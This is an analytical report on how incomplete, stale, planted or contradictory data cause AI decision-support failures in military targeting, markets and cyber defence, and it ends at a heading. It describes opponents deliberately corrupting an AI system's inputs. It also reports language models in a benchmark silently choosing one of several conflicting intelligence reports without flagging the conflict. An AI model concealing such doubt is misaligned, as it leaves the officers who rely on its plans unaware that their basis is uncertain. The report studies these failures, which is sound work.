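# How incomplete, messy and unstructured data cause AI decisions to fail in war, markets and other competitive settings

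## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Armed forces, trading firms, house-buying companies and cybersecurity teams use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through more information than their staff can read and recommend what to do. Some of that information is always missing, out of date or wrong. In many uses of AI, these faults make the results only slightly less accurate, but they can do much more harm in war and markets because somebody else profits from the mistake and there is seldom much time to check.

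In an imaginary case, a military planning staff must close tomorrow's target list at 18:00. One candidate is a warehouse in a river port. Four years ago an analyst correctly entered it in the database as an army fuel store. Two years later the army left and a food wholesaler took over the lease, but nobody updated the entry. At 17:20 the planning software ranks the warehouse third, and at 17:50 an officer approves it as a target.

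The label "fuel store" is a stale record, meaning an entry that was once correct but no longer is. It went from the database to an approved target list in four stages.

### Collection, combination, output, decision

The first stage is collection. That morning a satellite photographs lorries in the warehouse yard, and a local informant writes that deliveries at the port store have increased. Both observations are accurate but unrelated to fuel.

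The software then matches the photograph, the message and the old database entry by location and merges them into one record. The merged record carries the date of its newest item, so a four-year-old label looks as recent as the photograph. The record no longer shows the label's provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from and when someone last confirmed it.

The third stage is the model's output. A busy fuel store is an attractive target, so the model ranks it high, with a confidence of 91 per cent. That ranking is reasonable given the model's input.

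The last step is the officer's decision. She has half an hour to review sixty candidates. She checks a map, which also shows the label "fuel store" because it takes its labels from the same database, and she approves the strike. An error that passes several checks because they all rely on one faulty record is called a common-source error.

These stages loosely follow Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who sorted the work people can hand to machines into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. This report splits their analysis step in two because the warehouse's label lost its date before the model scored it. Faults can also enter earlier. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019), a primer for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, starts the chain when data is created, before anyone collects it.

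The planning software in the port is a decision-support system, which sorts data and recommends options to a person who makes the decision. Such systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early ones used decision trees that experts wrote by hand, but developers now train many on large amounts of data. A prominent military example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many data feeds and supports targeting. Every US combatant command held licences for it by early 2026, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

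Software that recommends targets but leaves the final decision to a person is exempt from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who point this out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think the exemption rests on a flawed presumption about how much the person still decides.

Markets often lack that last stage in its military form. A trading program may place thousands of orders without anyone approving them. People instead make their decision earlier, when they set the program's limits and let it run.

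### Faults in the data

A data defect is any fault in an input. There are six main sorts, and the examples below are again imaginary.

| Defect | In war | In a market |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The map shows no clinic where one stands | The file on a house omits its flooded cellar |
| Stale | A bridge that fell last week is still on the route plan | A valuation predates the closure of the town's main employer |
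| Wrong | A clerk swaps two digits of a grid reference | A typist adds a zero to a plot's area |
| Contradictory | One report puts a gun battery north of the river, another south | Two feeds give different prices for one share |
| Planted | A unit broadcasts fake radio traffic from an empty wood | A trader places large orders that he means to cancel |
| Lost in conversion | "No vehicles seen, heavy fog" becomes "vehicles: 0" | Software files "losses narrowed" as bad news |

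Arthur Holland Michel collected many examples of flawed real-world data in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned. A figure can be wrong even when nobody has made a mistake. He notes that early in the Iraq War, the satellite coordinates American forces often used to locate targets were accurate only to within a radius of 100 metres.

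His example of missing data is the American attack of 2015 on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the attacking aircraft's guidance system, which helped cause the hospital to be misidentified as a Taliban compound. The list existed but was missing from the aircraft, where it was needed, so an inspection of the headquarters database would not have revealed the problem.

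Adding sources helps when each measures the same thing and their errors are independent, since the errors then tend to cancel. But Holland Michel warns that combining sources that each have their own inaccuracies can also increase the total uncertainty. Something similar happened in the port case, where the photograph and the message contained no evidence about fuel but looked like two confirmations of the label once the software had joined them to it. Holland Michel also describes cascading errors, in which a small early fault, such as a civilian building misplaced on a map, causes errors in every later step of the planning.

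### Text and images

A program can use a price or a date directly. Text, images, audio and video are unstructured data, which means a person or another program must interpret them before they can fill the fields of a database. Interpretation can introduce errors even when the original data is accurate.

The fog report in the table is a small example of this problem. The patrol's sentence was true, but the zero in the database goes further, implying that somebody looked properly and found nothing. Later users of that field cannot tell whether anyone did. Sensors raise the same problem. Holland Michel observes that if a sensor cannot detect hidden objects, an empty reading does not prove that nothing is there.

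Militaries now buy software to do this interpreting in bulk. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, in which vision models pick out vehicles and buildings in imagery while language software searches text for the locations and intentions of hostile groups. They add that journalists often repeat Palantir's claims about its products without further scrutiny. How well such software works depends partly on how closely its input resembles its training data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that an image classifier trained on sharp pictures may do badly if combat provides only blurred ones.

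People convert data badly too, and a fair comparison with automated systems should account for that. Much of what American planners need to know about their own forces sits in individual units' slides and home-made spreadsheets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staffs had recently built the joint list of air targets this way, and that the copies at different commands were notoriously hard to keep consistent. They count mismatched versions as a risk to civilians and friendly troops. Army supply reports also have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect decision-support systems to remove many copying and retyping errors, which seems right. But automatic conversion introduces other errors, so whether it is an improvement has to be measured for each system.

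### What makes a setting competitive

Weather forecasters also work with imperfect data, but they have enormous quantities of it, the physics is well understood, and forecasts don't change the weather. Even so, forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, as *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) notes when comparing weather with war.

A competitive setting is one in which another party gains from your errors and can act on them. The main examples in this report are war, trading, house buying and cyber defence. The other party has reason to hide or falsify data. Armies conceal their best weapons and stage decoys, house sellers have reason not to mention damp they know about, and intruders in computer networks delete the logs that would reveal them. The gaps in the record therefore tend to occur where the missing fact would have been most useful, rather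 than at random. Probasco and colleagues add that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own side, since units with poor communications may not report their position or status.

Conditions also change in response to what you do. A large purchase moves the share price, and a company that buys many houses in one district changes the prices it uses to value the next house. After a successful strike, the enemy moves his remaining launchers and drives them differently, so the examples a model learned from go out of date. In cyber defence, an attacker who sees which of his actions set off an alarm will try others. Less has been published on data faults in cyber defence, but the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations*, which concerns attack more than defence, also warns that incomplete or adversarial data can distort AI decisions in unpredictable ways.

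Some of this uncertainty will remain no matter how much data is collected. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting what an enemy will do next to guessing an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors.

Delay can also do harm, because in the meantime a target may drive off, a rival may sign for the house, or an intruder may finish copying the files. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn work that took hours and sometimes days into seconds. Checking an old entry may still take a phone call and an afternoon, which becomes a larger share of the total time as the rest of the process speeds up. But haste can do harm too, and the ICRC notes that militaries themselves recognise "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

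### Three failures that look alike

In the port example, the data were wrong. If someone had updated the entry to "food wholesaler" and the model had still ranked the building as a fuel store, the model would have mishandled adequate data. If the software had correctly reported a 91 per cent match between the building and the warehouses in its training images, and the officer had taken this to mean a 91 per cent chance of a lawful military target, the officer would have misread a correct output. Confidence scores are easy to misread this way because they measure how well something fits patterns in the training data, and something can fit those patterns well and still be misidentified.

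All three failures can do the same damage, but their remedies have little in common. Better records don't help if the model doesn't use them, and a better model will still rely on a false label if it has no other information. Blaming "AI" for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, or for the losses of Zillow Offers, the house-buying business of an American property site, doesn't identify which of the three failures occurred.

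A rough test of whether the data or the model caused a failure is to correct the input and run the system again. If the answer is now right, the data were at fault. If a competent analyst would have reached the right answer from the original inputs, the model was at fault. Both can be true of the same failure. If the merged record had still included the age of the port's label, a well-built system should have detected that the label was out of date, so both the stale entry and the model would have been at fault.

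Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the risks in nearly the same way, into data failures, AI failures and automation bias, but they count unrepresentative training data as a data failure. Their example is a classifier that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes and then has to work in a desert. If the desert photograph is adequate, the fault lies with the model for mishandling it. The distinction matters in practice because checking the photograph would not have prevented that error.

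Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it. Probasco and colleagues include cases in which the user's own senses contradict the machine. Automation bias is easy to confuse with misreading the output, but an officer with this bias may understand the output perfectly well and fail to notice that it is wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry about a variant in which staff stop cross-checking because they assume the software has already done so.

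People sometimes catch the error. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a warning system that wrongly showed incoming missiles, which helped prevent a nuclear retaliation. Even a correct output that people read correctly can still lead to a bad decision. For example, a system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom it would be illegal to kill because he is wounded and out of the fight.

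### What each kind of evidence can show

The outcome that matters most is operational failure, meaning a harmful or costly result in real use rather than a low score in a test. No single method both observes it and explains it well. Theory can prove that bad data must do more harm under stated assumptions about an opponent or a deadline, but not how often those assumptions hold. Controlled tests are the best way to tell a data fault from a model fault, because the researcher knows the right answer and can spoil one input at a time. Their results may not carry over to real use, however, and UNIDIR, the United Nations institute, cautions that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in conflict as they did in testing. Experiments on people can establish whether advice changes decisions, but usually with lower stakes than a real strike or purchase. Field measurements and audits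 examine systems in use, but they rarely isolate a cause, and they are scarce for military software. Even among older combat models, Probasco and colleagues report, few that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. A case report can trace one error from the first record to the harm, but it cannot give a rate, because investigators write up disasters and seldom the errors that did no damage. Tests of remedies can show that a safeguard works against the faults its designers thought of, but an opponent who knows about the safeguard will look for faults it does not cover.

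## Theory: how opponents and deadlines raise the cost of bad data

How much harm a gap in the data does depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. An imaginary enemy column of 60 armoured vehicles and 40 trucks illustrates how they differ. An analyst wants to know the share of armour, which is actually 60 per cent, because a mostly armoured column may be about to attack, while a column of trucks is probably carrying supplies.

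### Why a value is missing

The mildest case is data missing completely at random, where the chance of a gap does not depend on anything about the vehicle. If scattered cloud hides half the armour and half the trucks, the photographs show 30 armoured vehicles and 20 trucks. The analyst has fewer vehicles to count, but armour still makes up 60 per cent of them.

Sometimes the chance of a gap depends on something the analyst can see. Statisticians confusingly call this "missing at random". Suppose 40 armoured vehicles and 10 trucks are in a valley, and 20 armoured vehicles and 30 trucks are on a plain. Thick cloud over the valley hides four-fifths of the vehicles there, whatever their type. The photographs now show 28 armoured vehicles out of 60, or 47 per cent. The analyst knows where the cloud was, so she can correct for it if she also has a radar that counts vehicles through cloud but can't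 identify their type. The radar counts 50 vehicles in each place, so she gives the two places equal weight. Armour makes up 80 per cent of the photographed vehicles in the valley and 40 per cent of those on the plain, so the average is 60 per cent again.

In the worst case, the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Suppose the enemy commander hides 50 armoured vehicles under camouflage nets and leaves every truck in the open. The photographs then show 10 armoured vehicles and 40 trucks, so the visible share of armour falls to 20 per cent and the column looks like a supply convoy. The same number of vehicles was visible under the scattered cloud, so the size of the gap does not show that the 20 per cent figure is misleading.

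Software that fills gaps by copying the visible pattern would count a fifth of the 50 unseen vehicles as armoured. It would then estimate that the column has 20 armoured vehicles, a third of the real number. More photographs of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise around the wrong figure, because the nets hide the same vehicles every time.

The analyst cannot tell from the photographs alone whether she is looking at cloud or nets, but she can safely give a range. Radar shows 100 vehicles, of which she has identified 10 as armour and 40 as trucks, so the true share of armour is between 10 and 60 per cent. Here it is 60 per cent, because the enemy chose which vehicles to hide. That choice also makes the middle of the range a poor guess.

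### Reading silence as evidence

Economists reply that withholding information can reveal that it is unfavourable. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold any of the facts he knows about his product but cannot lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. If disclosure is free and the buyer can detect when something has been left out, the buyer should assume that whatever is missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

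For example, suppose surveyors grade house cellars from A, which is dry, to E, which floods, and every seller has a survey. If buyers treated a seller who shows no survey as an average C, the owners of A and B cellars would show theirs. The silent sellers would then have C, D and E cellars, with an average of D, so the C owners would show theirs too. The D owners would follow, and anyone still silent would have an E. Economists call this unravelling.

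Silence stops being a reliable sign of bad news when it can have an innocent cause. Duke University's teaching slides *Disclosure models* (2025) note that company managers may stay silent because disclosure is costly or because they have no news to disclose. If a third of house sellers never commissioned a survey, the owner of a flooded cellar can stay silent and pass for one of them.

Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in machine learning in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*. They note that withholding is a problem only when some data also go missing innocently, since otherwise the decision-maker could reject every incomplete file. In one example, an American college accepts scores from either of two entrance tests. If it admits people who report a high score on one test and nothing on the other, an applicant with one high and one low score will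 withhold the low one. In their worked example, the best available rule rejects everyone who reports only a high score on the second test, including honest applicants who never took the first and deserve a place.

They then measured the damage on credit-approval records from four countries. They balanced the records so that guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, kept four fields per applicant and deleted a fifth of the values at random to represent data that nobody had hidden. For the ordinary method, they trained a separate model for each combination of available fields. They tested it first on applicants who reported everything they had, then on simulated applicants who hid whichever fields they could to improve their result. They also designed a method under which leaving out a field can never improve an applicant's result.

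| Credit records | Ordinary method, nothing withheld | Ordinary method, applicants withhold | Method that removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Germany | 63.1% | 50.8% | 63.9% |
| Poland | 67.0% | 51.1% | 65.9% |
| Taiwan | 66.5% | 59.0% | 64.8% |

On three of the four sets, withholding made the ordinary method little better than chance. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated applicants knew the decision rule and always found the best thing to hide. Another common method, which fills each gap with an average or most common value, fell only from 79.6 to 79.1 per cent on the Australian records. Hiding a value helps an applicant only if the software fills in a more favourable one, and there it usually didn't. When Krishnaswamy and colleagues used all the fields instead of four, the same method fell from 72.9 to 50.7 per cent on the Polish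 records. So a method can look safe against withholding because of a lucky feature of one data set.

Keeping the decision rule secret as a defence can lead to more mistakes. Shao (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled people who cannot see the current rule and so adapt to a weighted average of past ones. In one version of the result, the decision-maker's mistakes grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules. When γ is 0.9, that factor is ten. The model is abstract and not about war, but it is a reason to test secrecy before relying on it.

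Unravelling applies poorly to the armoured column. An enemy can use decoys to lie as well as hide, and he isn't asking the analyst for anything she can refuse until he shows her everything. Absence is still evidence if she knows what ought to be there and how likely she was to see it. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of armour in a wood, and her drone would spot it nine times in ten, an empty picture should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent. If the drone would spot it only two times in ten, the estimate should fall only to 44 per cent. And if she knows from captured documents that the brigade owns 60 armoured vehicles and she sees 10, she knows the other 50 are somewhere else or under nets.

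Assuming the worst about missing data also harms people whose gaps are innocent. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt such people, including immigrants without a credit history. A lender that assumes the worst would refuse them loans, and a targeting staff that treated every blank entry as hostile would endanger people at a clinic missing from its map.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

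Errors that nobody planted can also do harm if someone else decides which of them you act on. Suppose a county tax office and a house-buying company use the same valuation software. Its estimates are unbiased (right on average), and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $15,000, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within $15,000 of the true value. The tax office values every house, so its errors roughly cancel across the county.

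The company offers each owner exactly what the software estimates. The owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that value. So even though the software has no bias, the company buys only the houses it has overvalued. The average of the upper half of a normal curve is 0.80 standard deviations above the centre, so the company overpays by 0.80 × $15,000, or about $12,000 a house. It loses about $12 million on a thousand purchases.

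This is a form of the winner's curse, in which buyers who rely on noisy estimates tend to have overestimated the value of what they win. Here the sellers determine which offers succeed, whereas in an auction the rival bids do, and the highest bidder is likely to be the one whose estimate was furthest above the true value. Milgrom showed that winning is bad news about the value of the prize. Winning with a low bid is worse news, because it means that no competitor thought the prize was worth even a moderate offer.

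Offering less only partly solves the problem. If the company takes $12,000 off every offer, only owners whose houses it has overvalued by at least that much still accept. The share of owners who sell falls from 50 per cent to about 21 per cent, and the company still overpays by an average of about $8,500 per house. As long as owners know the true value and refuse anything below it, no discount can bring the average overpayment to zero. Halving the standard deviation with better data halves the overpayment.

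The business can still work if owners will accept less for a quick and certain sale. If they accept offers as low as $15,000 below true value, and the company offers $15,000 less than its estimates, half of them sell, at an average of about $3,000 below true value. A buyer such as Zillow Offers therefore needed to know both how accurate its valuations were and how much less its sellers would accept in return for convenience.

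A related effect, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse, occurs even without an opponent. Anyone who ranks options by noisy estimates and picks the top one tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. If ten houses are equally good and the estimates have the same $15,000 standard deviation, the highest estimate will be about $23,000 too high on average. With a hundred houses, it will be about $38,000 too high. The effect grows with the number of options and shrinks when their true values differ a lot, because then the top-ranked option is more likely to be the best.

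The standard correction is to move each estimate towards the average for its type, and to move noisier estimates further. If the houses' true values vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway. This requires knowing how much the true values and the errors each vary, which is reasonable for suburban houses with thousands of past sales but much harder for enemy headquarters.

Target lists select for errors in the same way. In the port example, the food warehouse made the list because it was still labelled as a fuel store. A fuel store mislabelled as a food warehouse would have been left off, and no reviewer would have seen the error. Suppose a database covers 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are fuel stores, all correctly labelled. If 1 per cent of the other 9,900 are wrongly labelled as fuel stores, the list gains 99 false entries. The database is 99 per cent accurate, but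 about half of the buildings it lists as fuel stores are something else. The accuracy of the whole database is therefore of little use to an officer who sees only the list.

### Acting now or checking first

Checking an entry takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a decision has a 0.95 probability of being right. Acting on it gains 1 unit if it is right and loses L units if it is wrong. A check catches 80 per cent of errors and never raises a false alarm, but the delay reduces the gain by 10 per cent. If the check finds an error, nobody acts, and nothing is gained or lost.

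Acting now is then worth 0.95 − 0.05L on average. Checking first lets through only a fifth of the errors, which cuts the error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, so it is worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.01L, or 0.855 − 0.01L.

| Loss from an error (L) | Act now | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.845 |
| 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.655 |

Acting at once is slightly better than checking first when an error loses no more than a success gains. When an error loses twenty times as much, acting at once is worse than doing nothing, even though the decision is right 19 times out of 20, and checking first restores most of the value. Acting at once and checking first are equally good when L, the loss from an error relative to the gain from a success, is just under 2.4.

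That break-even point varies considerably with the other numbers. If the delay removes 60 per cent of the gain, because launchers drive off quickly, checking is worthwhile only when the loss from an error is more than about 14 times the gain. If the data are worse and one decision in five is wrong, checking is worthwhile once the loss reaches half the gain. False alarms raise the break-even point, so a check that wrongly stops a tenth of the good decisions is worthwhile only when L is above about 4.5.

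In January, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that calls on the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what its makers and users intend. The sentence is about how fast the department adopts AI, not about how an officer should decide whether to approve a strike. But the strategy also makes decisions about how much checking to do, since it lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to remove and calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release.

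The calculation suggests that one rule cannot fit everything the strategy covers. One of its projects gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. L is perhaps 1 or less for drafting a routine memo, and the Department of War is right to prefer speed there. Another project builds AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which includes the steps that end in a strike. An error in that work may kill civilians or friendly troops, and L could easily be 20 or more. A fault in a system also recurs in every decision the system affects until somebody finds it, so the loss from skipping a test of the system is larger than the loss from skipping one check on one target.

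The case for speed is stronger when a delay lets the enemy do serious harm. Suppose that in the 10 per cent of good cases where checking loses the gain, the target is a missile launcher that escapes and then fires on a city. If that is a loss of 20, the same as a mistaken strike, checking first is worth about −1.25 and acting at once −0.05. Real launchers are so much more common than mistakes in this example that the escapes do more harm than the errors checking would prevent. With L at 20, acting at once is better whenever the loss from an escape is more than about seven times the gain. This argument doesn't apply to a target that can't move, such as a warehouse. A commander who says he has no time to check may therefore be right, but his claim depends on how much harm an escape would do, and someone can ask him for the numbers.

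Supporters of fast adoption can also argue that use is the quickest way to find faults, and the strategy calls for feedback from operators within days. I expect this to work where mistakes show up soon, as when a trading program loses money or a supply order goes to the wrong base. It works less well for strikes, since nobody may ever inspect the ruins of a building that was targeted by mistake. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. That is a little too strong, because the strategy calls for measures of "mission impact" as well as of use, though it names no error rate among them.

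### Several reviews of one record

The value of a check depends heavily on its catching 80 per cent of errors. A review that uses the same faulty record as the original decision will catch far fewer, because the errors have a common source. Adding more reviewers who use that record helps much less than it appears to.

Suppose a staff reviews 1,000 sites, 20 of them misclassified. Three reviewers work independently: one studies new imagery, one phones someone in the town, and one checks recent electricity use. If each catches 80 per cent of the errors that reach her, an average of 4 remain after the first review, 0.8 after the second and 0.16 after the third, so most such exercises would end with no errors.

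Suppose all three reviewers now use the same stale database, and each notices something odd in only 5 per cent of the bad entries. After three reviews, about 17 of the 20 errors remain (20 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewers can notice different errors. If they all notice the same one, 19 remain.

Both procedures produce three signatures for every site, so they look identical on paper. Anyone who mistook three reviews of the stale database for three independent ones would underestimate the remaining errors about a hundredfold. It would take 32 reviews of the stale database to catch as many errors as one independent review. If a check catches only 5 per cent of errors and the delay still loses 10 per cent of the gain, the check is worth making only if the loss from an error is at least 38 times the gain from a success. Staff under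 a deadline lose very little by skipping such a check and would do better to spend the time on one telephone call.

Software can give two records a common source without anyone noticing, as it did in the port, where the officer's map drew on the target database. As a platform merges more of an army's data, it may become harder to find independent data to check an entry against, unless the platform records where each entry came from.

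A faulty troop count misled planners before the fall of Mosul in 2014, as Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish describe in a commentary for CEPA, an American think tank that works on European security. US Central Command expected Iraqi forces to repel a few thousand Islamic State fighters, but the Iraqi rolls included "ghost soldiers", who drew half their pay in return for not turning up. The people who could have corrected the rolls were being paid to leave them wrong. Solly and Tarshish conclude that AI could not have prevented the disaster, since no algorithm can make up for wrong data. They co-founded a consultancy that advises on human-centred decision support, so they have an interest in that conclusion, and they offer no test of it. It seems right for a system given only the rolls, but a system that also had records of ration deliveries or mobile-phone traffic from the barracks might have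 exposed the mismatch, if anyone had collected them.

### Whether AI reduces uncertainty in war

If data are so easy to spoil, armies that use AI should come to value good data more. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes both data and human judgment more valuable in war, and that it will make people more important there.

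Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, describe machine learning as a cheap way to make predictions, where "prediction" means using available information to fill in what is missing. Recognising a tank in a blurred photograph is one example. A decision also requires data, judgment about which outcomes are worth having, and an action. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of the things they use with it, so cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Cheaper prediction should likewise raise the demand for data and judgment.

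Both are hard to get in war. Companies that use AI well have stable laws, common standards and customers who mostly don't want to deceive them. Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that the institutions behind commercial AI may be missing in war. In the 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the goals can be fixed in advance. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can do much of it. Strategy has neither, so people still have to do it. Intelligence work has plentiful data but requires difficult judgments, so people and machines have to share it. They place targeting errors in the category with clear goals but sparse data, where they consider automation especially risky because the machine has a definite instruction but too little data to carry it out reliably.

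The port warehouse doesn't fit that scheme very well, because the staff had plenty of data but none that showed whether the building still held fuel. "Plentiful" data must also be current and relevant to the question. Goldfarb and Lindsay say in the text that quality matters as well as quantity, but a planner who uses their two-way table as a guide could easily miss this.

They also expect opponents to respond. An enemy facing a good prediction machine has reason to corrupt the machine's data or change the problem, for example by fighting in a way the training data never covered. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a shorter account of the same study, says that any source of strength in war becomes an attractive target. It predicts more delay and confusion, where others expect faster and more decisive wars. As evidence, it says that AI in the early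 fighting in Ukraine was useful mainly in cyber defence, logistics and intelligence analysis, which relied on peaceful institutions away from the front.

Military adoption of AI has since gone further. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare refers to reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in starting its operations in Iran, and argues that AI is not spreading through the military as it does through private firms. The reported use is evidence against the expectation that armies would limit AI to administrative work. It doesn't show whether the data were good enough for the job, which Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt.

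Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is weaker where it claims that cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable. In a working paper on the economics of prediction, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgment reinforce each other only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complex situations, they add, the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction allows the whole decision to be automated. If an army can write down in advance what to do for every prediction, better predictions may reduce the need for case-by-case judgment. And if judgment in war is as hard as Goldfarb and Lindsay say, prediction and judgment may not reinforce each other as their bread-and-butter comparison implies. Their claim about data is safer because it requires only that a prediction made from false inputs be worth little.

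The opposing view is that AI will reduce uncertainty because it can combine far more sources than a human staff can. *Data Science in Military Decision-Making* (2024), a review of 158 academic articles, suggests that processing more reliable and detailed data faster than a competitor may help decide who wins. Some officials hope for more. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, quote a Russian statement that AI could change military calculations by "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment".

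Combining sources helps more when their errors are more independent. Suppose ten sensors each locate a gun battery with a typical error of 100 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging the ten cuts the typical error to about 32 metres. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all ten use the same map, the average is still off by about 74 metres, and adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring that below about 71. Adding one sensor that doesn't use the map would reduce the error more than adding another hundred that do.

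Even with perfect sensors, an enemy's next move would be uncertain, as it is in rock, paper, scissors. Poker and StarCraft programs cope with hidden information and deliberate bluffing, but the rules of those games fix what a player can hide and do.

The optimistic view therefore holds only if several conditions are met together. The sources must fail for different reasons. At least some of them must detect what the enemy is trying to hide, so that the analyst can correct for hidden tanks as she could for a valley covered by cloud. The question must be mostly about present facts, such as where the guns are, rather than about what an enemy will choose to do. And the system's owners must be able to update it at least as fast as the opponent can change his methods. These conditions may well hold for tracking ships on the open sea, where a hull is hard to hide and radar and satellites fail in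 different ways, but they are less likely to hold for working out who is inside a building.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's view also depends on two conditions: corrupting or hiding data must stay easier than collecting and checking it, and commanders must be unable to specify in advance what they want done in most of the cases that matter. If cheap drones and satellites made almost everything on a battlefield visible almost all the time, the first condition could fail, and their argument would be much weaker, at least for finding vehicles and guns.

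Their critics also complain about the balance of the literature. The 2024 review found that 68 per cent of its articles concentrated on opportunities and 32 per cent on risks, but in social science journals 59 per cent concentrated on risks. The review raises the concern that policymakers who read mainly those journals get too gloomy a picture. It also found no quantitative study focused on risks among its articles on military subjects. The search took place in February 2022 and does not cover later work, but until then the academic argument about the dangers of military data science had gone on almost entirely without measurements.

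## Controlled tests: language models given missing or contradictory reports

Controlled tests, in which researchers spoil part of a model's input and measure how far its score falls, are older than today's language models. From the late 2010s, researchers added blur, noise and artificial fog to standard collections of photographs and measured how quickly image classifiers lost accuracy. Others deleted values from tables and compared ways of filling the gaps, much as Krishnaswamy and colleagues did with credit records. Newer benchmarks for satellite images, cited in *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also simulate a change in a sensor's sensitivity or a switch to another sensor. In most such tests, the model only has to recognise or predict something. Large language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of text, can produce a whole plan of action, so researchers can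 now test how bad data affect the plan.

### A test built from past wars

In *WARBENCH* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested nine language models on 136 military scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. Three were leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large models that anyone can download, and three were small enough to run on a laptop. The companies that made the commercial models have since released stronger ones.

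One scenario resembles the fighting in Chad's capital in 2008. The model commands government troops around a presidential palace. Rebels on the upper floors of a six-storey office block have cut the road to the airport. A maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people stands behind the block, across a 30-metre courtyard, and rubble would fall on it if the block collapsed. The government has four tanks with 18 shells between them. The prompt also describes the weather, the age of the building and the rebels' radios, among other details.

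Each plan could earn up to ten points: three for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each marked every plan using checklists that military law experts had designed. Li and colleagues averaged the three marks and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

They then damaged the scenarios in two ways. To imitate missing information, they removed 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the sentences at random, removing the same sentences for every model. To imitate contradictory intelligence, they replaced the same percentages of the tactical data points with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources.

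Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with the full text, at 0.84. It scored 0.82 with 20 per cent of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictions lowered scores more, and at 40 per cent contradiction Claude scored 0.48. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, fell from 0.17 to 0.06 at the same level.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that performance collapses when 40 per cent of the information is degraded fairly describes Claude's score with contradictory reports, but not with missing sentences. With 40 per cent of the sentences missing, Claude lost only about an eighth of its score. The sharp fall came between 40 and 60 per cent missing.

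Li and colleagues also read the plans and found that when more than 40 per cent of the text was missing, models often relied on the simplest figures left. If the terrain and the position of civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, a plan might be little more than a comparison of those numbers. Given conflicting reports, models tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the conflict, so an officer reading the plan would have no warning that its basis was in doubt.

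The paper doesn't report how often either behaviour occurred. It describes the models as failing to become cautious or ask for clarification, but its example prompt included the instruction "You must draft a detailed, novel Course of Action". The rubric gives no points for waiting or asking. A plan to hold position and send out a patrol might earn the two points for protecting troops, but probably few of the other eight. So *WARBENCH* can't show whether the models would have asked for more information if they had been free to.

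### What a perfect planner would score

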